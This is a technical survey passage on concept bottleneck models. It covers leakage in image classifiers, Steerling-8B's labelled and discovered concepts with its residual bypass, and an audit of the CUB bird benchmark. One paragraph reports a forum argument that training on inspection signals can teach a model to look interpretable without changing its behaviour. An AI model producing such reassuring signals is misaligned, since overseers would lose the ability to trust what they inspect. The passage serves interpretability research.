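To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues fixed the average number of concepts that explain a prediction. For each image and class, they multiplied each concept's score by its weight to get its contribution, then counted how many of the largest contributions it took to reach 95% of the total. The table gives accuracy when this count averages five.

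| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, vision transformer | 48.1% | 60.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 76.2% |

The Discover-then-Name model's ImageNet accuracy falls from the 79.5% that Rao and colleagues reported to 60.2%, so much of the original accuracy came from many small contributions that a reader would ignore. The model is also at a disadvantage in the CUB comparison, because it has to use CLIP's general features while M-CBM uses a backbone trained on CUB's bird species.

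M-CBM does not remove leakage. When De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts with random words, accuracy was clearly worse with three to five contributing concepts, but about the same with ten or more. M-CBM's scores predicted GPT-4.1's labels for CUB test images with an average AUC of 0.90, which shows that the backbone can learn those labels but doesn't establish that they are right. For skin lesions, GPT-4.1 named some units after skin tone, probably because of visual artefacts from the highlighting. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no systematic way to tell whether a concept score depends on the intended evidence or on something that tends to accompany it.

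### When a discovered concept contradicts the human ones

A discovered unit can also have a consistent meaning that does not fit the human concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a hidden concept makes the relationships between known concepts look contradictory. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But travelling down towards the centre of the Earth brings a person closer to both, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

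To find such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare two supervised concepts from a CBM with an unsupervised direction from an SAE trained on the same features. Suppose the similarity between the two known concepts is −0.5, and their similarities to the SAE direction are −0.6 and −0.7. Both known concepts fall when the SAE direction rises, so they should tend to move together, and the product of their similarities to it is positive (0.42). But their direct similarity is negative. Because these signs disagree, the three are "frustrated", with a strength of 0.42. For each pair of known concepts, the method looks for the SAE direction that gives the strongest frustration, then averages these strengths over all pairs.

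An ordinary cosine similarity would give equal importance to features that have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by a black-box model's sensitivity to the features. For concept directions q and d, the unscaled similarity is

$$q^\top \bar{F} d, \qquad \bar{F} = \text{average of } p(1-p)\, g g^\top$$

Here p is the black-box model's predicted probability of a positive label, and g is the gradient of its logit with respect to the features. The average covers inputs near the decision boundary, where p(1 − p) is largest. The researchers simulated a flat and a round Earth 50 times each, with depth hidden from the CBM. The weighted measure was significantly higher on the round Earth (p-value 0.005), while the ordinary measure did not differ reliably between the two (p-value 0.12).

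The weighted measure also cannot detect frustration if the black-box model is linear. In that case, g is the same for every input, so every similarity is exactly 1 or −1 and the signs always agree. The measure works only if the black-box model uses different features for different inputs near the decision boundary.

Parisini and colleagues also detected frustration in the features of pretrained language and vision models. When they added the missing concept to the interpretable model, the relationships among its other concepts changed and fitted the unsupervised ones better. A designer can therefore use a high score to detect that the list of human concepts is incomplete and to choose which SAE direction to examine. Someone still has to interpret that direction, and a new supervised concept needs its own labels.

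## Steerling-8B: labelled and discovered concepts in a language model

A bird classifier can work with about a hundred concepts, but a model that writes text on any subject needs many thousands, and no list will cover everything it writes about. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues addressed such gaps with concept bottleneck generative models, which generate data from both labelled and unlabelled concepts. An extra loss discourages the unlabelled concepts from repeating the labelled ones.

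*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same loss in a model of proteins. The loss reduces the cosine similarity between the labelled and unlabelled embeddings so that they end up orthogonal (at right angles). But orthogonal embeddings can still contain the same information. For example, if a concept's score is c, the labelled embedding could be (c, 0) and the unlabelled one (0, c). These are orthogonal for every input, but both contain c.

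Ismail also co-founded Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained it with 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled, "discovered" ones.

Most language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time from left to right. Steerling, a diffusion language model, instead starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, beginning with whichever it can predict most confidently. At each position, 32 layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, and an output head converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The concept layer is just before the output head.

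### Labels for 11 billion passages

An earlier version of the report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), explains how a system called Atlas produced the concepts and their labels. It works in three stages:

1. **Tagging.** The language model Mistral Small read 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents and gave each one 10 to 15 short tags, such as "anime" or "fishing techniques". Most passages were about 150 tokens long. This produced 14 million different tags.
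2. **Grouping.** A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning. Mistral Small rated how well each cluster held together, and the researchers discarded about 17,000. Mistral Small then named the others, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left about 33,600 topics. The researchers added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and AI alignment.
3. **Labelling.** The researchers trained a much smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged passages to assign these concepts, then ran it on all 11 billion passages in the training data.

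A full table of passages by concepts would have about 370 trillion entries, compared with 1.32 million for the CUB bird photographs. People could check only a tiny part of it, so Mistral Small also rated how relevant the labels were to their passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), with 2 meaning a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. The smaller model's labels, which Steerling learned from, averaged only 2.94 on passages the smaller model had not trained on.

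Guide Labs counts any score of 2 or more as a success, because Atlas is meant to miss as little as possible. People who rated small samples from the first two stages gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral Small did. Even allowing for that, many of Steerling's labels name something only marginally present in the passage.

### Testing the names on people

A language model can invent a plausible name for a cluster that has no common meaning. To check for this, Guide Labs showed nine people lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept. The measure is called lift:

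$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If a word makes up 1% of the text labelled with a concept and 0.01% of all text, its lift is 100. The participants had to name the concept from the words alone and rate how clearly the words formed one concept. Across 100 concepts, they found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline case in 27% and mostly noise in 17%.

In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Some of the names were distractors that described related but different concepts.

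| Source of the name | Mean fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| Distractor with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Distractor from a nearby subject category | 2.08 |

Atlas therefore names word lists at least as well as people do, and the low scores for distractors show that the raters did not accept every plausible phrase. But the test covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. It also left out the weaker step, deciding which passages contain a concept. Because the test was done before the concepts were used in Steerling, it provides no evidence about what Steerling's own units represent.

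### Splitting each output score

Two small networks read the hidden state h and return a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Every concept also has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. With $k_i$ and $K_i$ for the score and embedding of a labelled concept, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ for those of a discovered one, the two parts are

$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

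A residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, contains whatever the two parts miss. The output head receives the sum

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The head is linear, so the score for a token y, whose weights are $W_y$, splits into three terms:

$$\text{score}(y) = \underbrace{W_y \cdot \hat{k}}_{\text{labelled}} + \underbrace{W_y \cdot \hat{u}}_{\text{discovered}} + \underbrace{W_y \cdot \varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

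Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and h is (2.4, 1.6) at the position after "ice". The concept "dessert" has a score of 0.8 and the embedding (2, 1), so k̂ is (1.6, 0.8). If û is (0.6, 0.4), the residual is (0.2, 0.4). If the token "cream" has weights of (1.5, 0.5), the labelled concept contributes 2.8 to the token's score, the discovered concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 4.4.

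The labelled term splits further into one contribution per concept, so a user can rank the labelled concepts by how much each contributes to a word. After the later stages of training, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active at each position.

The split is exact, but it would be exact even with random embeddings, because the residual makes up any difference. Whether the contributions mean anything depends on training.

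### What the losses require

Atlas labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without saying where. The concept loss therefore combines the scores from all the masked tokens t in the passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If "dessert" scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three masked tokens, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. The loss is −ln 0.784 = 0.24 if the passage has the label and −ln 0.216 = 1.53 if it doesn't. Madsen and colleagues describe the labels as positive-only, so a missing label should not count as evidence that the concept is absent. However, their printed formula penalises the model for detecting an unlabelled concept.

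This loss does little to put the high score on the right token, since the scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would give the same loss in any order. A score of only 0.01 on each of 75 masked tokens also gives a passage probability of 0.53, so a concept can count as more likely present than absent even though no token shows a clear sign of it.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply what the labelled ones leave out. If k̂* is the labelled part built from the Atlas labels instead of the model's predictions, the loss is the average of

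$$\big\| \hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}^*) \big\|^2$$

The independence loss discourages the discovered part from duplicating the labelled part. For a batch of M masked tokens, let Φ and Ψ hold the labelled and discovered parts after subtracting their averages, and let d be 4,096. The loss is

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2 (M - 1)} \big\| \Psi^\top \Phi \big\|_F^2$$

This loss sums the squared covariances between each number in k̂ and each number in û. Unlike the earlier orthogonality loss, it penalises the copy in the (c, 0) and (0, c) example, because the first number of one embedding rises and falls with the second number of the other. The reconstruction loss and this version of the independence loss update only the network for discovered concepts.

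Like the cross-correlation penalty in residual models for images, the independence loss removes only linear dependence. Madsen and colleagues defend this choice because the output head is also linear. If the covariances are zero, the labelled and discovered contributions to a token's score are uncorrelated across the data. This helps separate their average effects, but a user who switches off a concept such as "medicine" may still leave medical information in the discovered concepts. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this limitation in a concept bottleneck for single-cell data. It keeps the model unchanged and compares the linear penalty with a kernel-based one, which can also detect non-linear dependence.

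### With the residual, the bottleneck disappears

Substituting the definition of ε into the sum gives

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

The output head receives the original hidden state, as it would in a language model with no concept layer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Guide Labs' released software also adds the residual back before the output head when the model runs. Deleting the whole concept layer would therefore not change any generated word unless a user edits something.

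Any constraint must come from training. One source is dropout, which randomly sets some entries of the residual to zero so that the head cannot rely on them. The dropout rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% in a shorter second stage. In the "cream" example, losing the residual's second entry would lower the token's score from 4.4 to 4.2, ignoring dropout's usual rescaling. The constraint is mild because most of the residual still reaches the head.

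Another source is teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted labelled part with k̂* for some of the training. If the residual still comes from the model's predictions, the sum no longer equals h, so the head has to use the labelled concepts. When the researchers let teacher forcing fall to zero in a small test model, the match between concept embeddings and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5. When they used teacher forcing half the time, it reached about 3.7. An algebraic explanation is that, with the full residual present, any change to k̂ produces an opposite change in ε, so the word-prediction loss doesn't train the concept embeddings.

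Dropping the residual would restore a strict bottleneck. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described such a design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. The head received only k̂ + û, and they reported that the model's test scores almost matched those of ordinary models. In the 2026 experiments, however, removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of completing a description, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Its loss on unseen text was also clearly higher throughout training, and the researchers kept the residual.

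### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues track four properties. The concept loss and independence loss are the training losses, computed on unseen text. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts rather than the residual. Known concept alignment tests whether a concept's embedding favours words that fit its name. Given the name, a short description and the tokens the embedding favours most, Mistral Small rates the match from 1 to 5.

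The table shows Steerling after its main training run, after the second stage and after training to follow instructions.

| Measure | Better if | Main run | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

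Steerling's low concept loss does not establish that the model detects concepts well, because the loss averages over 33,732 concepts and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. In the Atlas tests on unseen passages, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 8.3/33,732, would have a loss of 0.0023. Steerling's loss rounds to 0.002, so it may be no lower.

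Concept contribution has a different problem. It adds up the sizes of the terms and ignores their signs. With A, B and R for the labelled, discovered and residual terms of a token's score, it is

$$\frac{|A| + |B|}{|A| + |B| + |R|}$$

Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones −5 and the residual 1. The concepts cancel out and the residual supplies the whole score, but the formula gives the concepts a share of 10/11, or 91%. It also combines labelled and discovered concepts, so a high share could come mostly from concepts that nobody has named. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, gives a share of over 84% as evidence that the model does not rely only on the residual. The figure supports that modest claim, but it doesn't show how much of the output depends on the labelled concepts.

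### Do the measures improve with scale?

The main claim of the 2026 report is that interpretability improves as models grow. Madsen and colleagues trained both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models with the concept layer, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. All four measures improved with more computation in both families. At a fixed amount of computation, larger models had lower concept and independence losses, while alignment depended mainly on the amount of training text.

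The small models with a concept layer used between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31, although the report describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used roughly 250 times as many as the largest of these. Predictions for Steerling based on the small models were close for concept contribution (0.915 predicted, 0.876 measured) and alignment (3.87 predicted, 3.77 measured).

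Whether Steerling did better or worse than expected on independence depends on the prediction method. A curve based on total computation predicted 2.16, so Steerling's 1.55 looks better than expected. A second curve, which used model size and amount of text separately and fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. Steerling's result was about two and a half times that value, which is worse than expected.

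The independence loss also rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's main run. The researchers attribute this to training that, by then, both masked most of the input tokens and relied less on teacher forcing. Changes in the second stage reduced the loss, but instruction training raised it again, to 2.863. The evidence for better separation therefore comes mainly from the small models. In 2025, Ismail and colleagues had also found that concept detection stayed flat across model sizes, a less positive result than the claim that everything improves with scale.

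### The discovered concepts

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names a discovered concept by finding the tokens that its embedding favours most. One concept favours British spellings, another favours "you" in six languages, and others correspond to typing errors or spelled-out numbers. Someone listing concepts in advance would probably miss some patterns of this kind, such as broken Unicode characters.

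These names describe which words a concept makes more likely, whereas researchers usually name units in image models by what activates them. A concept that favours medical words might become active because the passage is about medicine, or because of some other pattern that often comes before medical words.

Guide Labs compared the discovered concepts with the labelled ones on a coherence score computed from the model's embeddings. The labelled concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and the discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated both groups similarly for crispness and usefulness, but it based its ratings on each concept's top tokens and name, not on the passages that activated the concept.

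The discovered concepts can also represent less than one might expect from their number. To save memory, Steerling builds all 101,196 embeddings by combining the same 256 vectors in different proportions. The discovered part can therefore vary in at most 256 independent directions, while the hidden state has 4,096. In a test on the smaller model, giving each concept a separate embedding raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90. Performance on language tasks did not improve, and at Steerling's size the separate embeddings would have taken about 15 times as much memory, so the researchers kept the compressed version.

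The compression may also explain why labelled and discovered concepts occupy separate regions on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, a separation that Guide Labs presents as evidence of new knowledge. Embeddings built from the same 256 lists could form their own region regardless of what they represented.

Madsen and colleagues also tested five discovered concepts for each labelled one, instead of three. The larger set did not improve the interpretability measures or performance. This suggests the number of concepts was not the main limit, although both versions used the same 256 lists.

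### The cost in performance

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests of language, knowledge and mathematics. Older open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% (LLaMA 2) and 67.3% (OLMo 2). The closest comparison is LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about twice as much computation as Steerling and averaged 61.8%. After instruction training, the gap between the two was wider on a different set of six tests, where Steerling scored 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7%.

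The concept layer may not be the cause of the model's weakness. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of the weakness to having too little mathematics and code in the training data, and to masking too much of the text late in the main run. Changing both in the second stage raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 29.8% to 46.4%. They did not train an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, which they would need to isolate its effect.

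They did train such pairs at smaller sizes, and concluded that the layer adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. Loss fell faster with the layer than without it as computation increased. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the same list of concepts takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling, so the small models start at a disadvantage that shrinks with size. The results give no sign that the penalty grows, but they don't measure it at Steerling's size.

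### Do the concepts drive the output?

Soon after the model's release, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* argued that training concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post compared this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to produce reassuring signals without changing its behaviour.

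Because the split is linear, setting "dessert" to zero in the earlier example and leaving the other terms alone lowers the score for "cream" by exactly 2.8, from 4.4 to 1.6. The concept score is therefore part of the calculation, not a label attached afterwards. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* makes this argument for controlling the model by editing its concept scores.

The reply works only if the residual stays fixed. If the software recalculated ε after the edit, it would add back what the user had removed, and the score would return to 4.4. More importantly, the same arithmetic holds for any direction in the hidden state, including a meaningless one, because removing part of a sum always changes the total by that amount. The concept scores are also computed from h after all 32 layers, so an exact effect on the last step does not show that the model used "dessert" to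 reach its prediction.

Guide Labs accepts part of this criticism. It distinguishes causal faithfulness, where a contribution correctly predicts the effect of an edit, from semantic faithfulness, where the name correctly describes what the score represents. In its example, a "sports" score also contains hidden information about gender, so the name is incomplete even though the effect of an edit is still predictable. This is leakage in the usual sense, and the linear split cannot reveal it.

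Editing the scores directly can also make unrelated words more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the output, publishing words became less likely, but words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their weights pointed the opposite way. The researchers therefore limit the subtraction to tokens that the concept favours. They also push the hidden states in the later layers away from the concept.

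To make the model write about a concept, the researchers add the concept's embedding to the hidden states in those later layers, not just to the final sum. The result depends on how the remaining layers process the addition, which the linear split does not predict. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, never became active however strongly the researchers added them. The second stage therefore included short periods of training the model to respond to these additions, using text with concept labels on individual tokens.

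In tests on 72 concepts, a language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, main run | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept named in the prompt, main run | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
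| Steering, main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The embeddings can change what the model writes, which answers the strongest version of the forum objection. But naming the concept in the prompt gave much better text and a slightly higher combined score, even without the extra training.

Steering also doesn't show whether a concept score depends on the right words in the input. Ismail and colleagues proposed checking this with Integrated Gradients, the saliency method used on bird photographs, with a mask token as the baseline. A mask token is a better baseline than a black image because Steerling was trained on masked text, where the token stands for missing information. None of the four interpretability measures includes such a check, so there is still much less evidence for grounding than there is that editing a concept changes the output.

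## The 2026 audit of the bird benchmark: where concept scores get their evidence

To check whether a concept score is grounded, researchers need a record of where the evidence for the concept should be. For the CUB bird photographs, that record is the marked positions of 15 body parts. Wah and colleagues had five workers mark each part and took the median position, whereas only one worker answered each attribute question. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, found that paid online workers mark bird parts as accurately as bird enthusiasts do, so these positions are probably among the dataset's more reliable labels.

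Researchers have since used the positions to replace the 2021 saliency test's visual judgements with measurements. The results affect most of the field. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020, 72 of which used CUB.

### Comparing a map's peak with the marked part

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe, for example, a standard CBM that gave one bird a probability of 86.4% for "grey forehead". When they removed the bird's head from the photograph, the probability fell only to 82.7%. A Grad-CAM map for the concept highlighted the underside of the bird.

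To measure this across the dataset, they cropped each photograph to the bird and made a map for every concept that belongs to a body part. They then centred a box of 90 by 90 pixels on the map's strongest point. A concept passes if the marked part lies inside the box. The concept trustworthiness score is the share of passes, averaged over the C concepts:

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{part}_c(x) \in \text{box}_c(x)\big]$$

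Here $I_c$ is the set of images that have concept c, and the bracket counts 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Standard CBMs had trustworthiness scores between 11.7% and 26.2% across eight backbones. The box covers about 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size for these backbones, so a box placed at random might score about as well. Label-free CBMs scored between 12.0% and 32.3%, and post-hoc CBMs between 10.7% and 46.4%. Among the standard CBMs, the one with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest trustworthiness score. That model used a vision transformer, and all three transformers scored low. Their low scores may be partly due to the maps, which the researchers made with Grad-CAM++, a relative of Grad-CAM designed for convolutional networks.

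Huang and colleagues suspected that CBMs lose location information when they average features over the whole image. Their model instead compares each position with 2,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, and predicts the concepts from each prototype's best match. With three further losses that keep features aligned with image positions and separate concepts that belong to different parts, it scored between 42.4% and 70.5%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because its maps come from its prototypes, while the other models' maps come from Grad-CAM++. A removal test gives some independent support, since blacking out the relevant part reduced concept accuracy much more in the full model than in a version without the extra losses.

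### Changing the image outside the relevant region

Altering the image and measuring the concept score again avoids the doubts about saliency maps. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features sufficient to predict the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the concept score.

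Their harshest test searches for the most damaging change. With $x'$ for an altered image that matches x inside the local region of concept j, it measures

$$\max_{x'} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big|$$

and averages the result over the concepts. Raman and colleagues call this "locality leakage", although it does not measure leakage of label information into the scores.

The researchers ran the test on simple drawings with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, each shape independent of the others. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. Even so, changes outside the relevant position could shift a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. Deeper networks were still more sensitive when the researchers held the number of parameters constant. The altered drawings may not resemble anything in the training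 data, so the test reveals a weakness but doesn't show that it matters on ordinary images.

A milder test compares real images that have the same true value for a concept and records the largest difference between their scores. This difference shrank as the training data included more combinations of concepts, which fits the playing-card results of Furby and colleagues. With half of the available combinations, it was about 0.06 on the drawings and 0.14 on CUB. But in photographs, two birds with the same label for "black wing" have different wings, so some of the difference in scores may come from the wings themselves.

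Raman and colleagues' most direct test on photographs was masking. They blacked out an area around one body part, except for any pixels closer to another part, and measured the average change in a concept's score. They compared masking the concept's own part with masking unrelated parts. The table gives the results on CUB, including those for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector.

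| Model | Own part masked | Unrelated part masked |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

In all three models, hiding the relevant part had almost the same effect as hiding an unrelated one. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was hidden. Masks filled with the dataset's average colour gave similar results. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the CBM did somewhat better, with changes of 0.144 and 0.095.

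Raman and colleagues are hopeful about concept embedding models, partly because these models were less sensitive to the adversarial changes. The masking results give little reason for that hope. A concept score should change when its own part is hidden, so a score that barely changes whichever part is hidden is stable but not grounded.

They also prove that a concept closely tied to several others can be predicted from those others with low error. For example, if 95% of birds with black wings have black tails and 95% of birds without black wings don't have black tails, a "black tail" score based only on the wings can be 95% accurate. Class-level labels make such ties perfect, because the species determines all 112 concepts.

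### How far the bird labels can be trusted

These tests don't show how much of the problem comes from the models and how much from the labels. Saralajew and colleagues examined both in their October 2026 audit. They first compared the class-level labels with the workers' original answers for each image and found that the two matched on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Workers had also rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Keeping only the answers with the highest rating, about 55% of the total, raised agreement only to 84%.

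Some of the disagreement comes from hidden parts and from differences between males and females, which the majority vote erases. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing a bird's body and tail when only its head was visible. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present but the species label listed it as absent. Hidden parts would mostly produce the opposite mismatch, so voting and worker error probably account for more of the disagreement than hidden parts do.

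When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections, they used the record of hidden parts to set any concept that was out of view to zero. They did not use it in training, so their models learned to predict the usual leg colour of a species even for birds whose legs were hidden. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also uses the majority vote, but warns that it can harm fairness.

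Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model reporting only the visible evidence would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and that CBMs with 95% concept accuracy must therefore get some of their answers from the species. The 82% figure depends on the workers' answers being correct, however, and the audit's own results suggest that it is slightly too low. CBMs trained on the per-image labels matched the class-level labels 84% of the time, more often than the workers did. Training seems to have averaged out some of the workers' random errors, and a careful observer might also exceed 82%.

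The species labels contain errors as well. Bird experts who reviewed the whole dataset for Van Horn and colleagues found 494 mislabelled photographs, about 4% of the total. In 252 of them, the bird belonged to none of the 200 species. Under class-level labelling, each mislabelled photograph receives all 112 concept labels of the wrong species.

To find out how much the per-image concepts reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' answers alone. The best of them, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of test birds correctly. Dropping the less certain answers did not improve accuracy. The true class-level concepts, by contrast, are enough to identify every species.

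The 37.5% figure is a reference point that an image model can exceed, because the model can use shades and proportions that a yes/no answer leaves out and can learn from many noisy answers at once. But most published CBMs exceed 70% on CUB, so the visible concepts, as workers recorded them, do not account for that accuracy.

### Concept embedding models and the bypass gap

The additional information can reach the prediction by going around the concept scores. Concept embedding models make this possible, although their designers intended the opposite. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, wanted the accuracy of a wide layer without adding unlabelled units, which respond poorly to interventions. For each concept i, their network computes two vectors from the image, $c_i^+$ for when the concept is present and $c_i^-$ for when it is absent. A scoring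 function turns the pair into a probability $p_i$, which the model trains against the concept label. The task head receives the mixture

$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^-$$

To correct a concept, a user sets $p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the model sets each probability to its true value a quarter of the time, so the head learns to respond to corrections.

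The user inspects the probabilities, but the head receives the vectors. Suppose two birds have a probability of 0.9 for "black wing". The first bird's vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 1), which give a mixture of (1.8, 1). The second bird's are (2, −1) and (0, −1), which give (1.8, −1). The head can distinguish the birds by the sign of the second number, even though their probabilities are identical. Setting both probabilities to 1 doesn't remove this difference. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, the head receives 1,792 numbers for each bird, while the user sees only the 112 probabilities.

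The original paper states that all information in the model flows through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole vector, but its own results complicate this claim. The vectors for "white wings" formed smaller groups by species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained the model on 28 of the 112 concepts, and a simple linear classifier predicted the other 84 from the vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They took this as a sign of interpretability, but with class-level labels, a representation that identifies the species also reveals every other concept. The model also tolerated a few wrong corrections well, which they thought might be because the vectors still contained information about the task.

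Saralajew and colleagues measured how much a model depends on information outside its concept scores. They froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe that predicts the species from those scores alone. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the probe's. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Training labels | Model | Own head | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Bypass gap |
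|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 |
| Class-level | Concept embedding model | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 |
| Per-image | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
| Per-image | Concept embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 |

A weak probe would also produce a gap, so the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the concept embedding model's vectors. It reached 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, both close to the model's own accuracy. The missing information was therefore in the vectors. Parisini and colleagues similarly found, using their leakage measures, that extra label information in the vectors is the main source of these models' accuracy.

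The CBM's gaps provide a baseline for judging the others. Its head receives only the scores, so its gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points probably come from the difference between training a head jointly and fitting a probe afterwards. Against this baseline, the concept embedding model's gap of 7.2 points is moderate evidence of a bypass, and its gap of 15.3 points is strong evidence. The larger gap occurs with per-image labels, which contain less information about the species and so leave more for the vectors to add.

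However, the CBM can have a small gap even if its scores contain information beyond the named concepts, because everything it uses to predict the species passes through those scores. With per-image labels, the scores predicted the species 57.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the workers' true answers, so the scores do seem to contain such information.

Rounding the scores makes little difference with class-level labels, because a list of 112 yes/no values is enough to identify a species. After rounding, the concept embedding model's scores differed from the nearest species' official list in only about four places on average, as they would if the model used the species shortcut. That species was the correct one 70.5% of the time.

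### How patch size changes what the scores contain

Saralajew and colleagues then looked for the design choices that let species information into the scores. The most important was the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a given feature. In a ResNet50 backbone, it covers most or all of the image, so a score for "black wing" can depend on the head or the background. BagNet is a backbone built to limit every feature to a square patch. The audit used patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide in 224-pixel-wide images cropped around the bird. The largest patch covers about 2% of the image.

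All the models in this experiment follow one template. At each position (u, v), the model computes a separate vector $z_i$ for each concept and compares it with a learned concept vector $p_i$. The score is the highest cosine similarity anywhere in the image:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\, \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big)$$

Most versions were trained only on class-level concept labels. A linear probe on the frozen concept scores then measured how much information they contain about the species. Species predictions come only from this probe, so they cannot bypass the concept scores.

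| Backbone | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, whole image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
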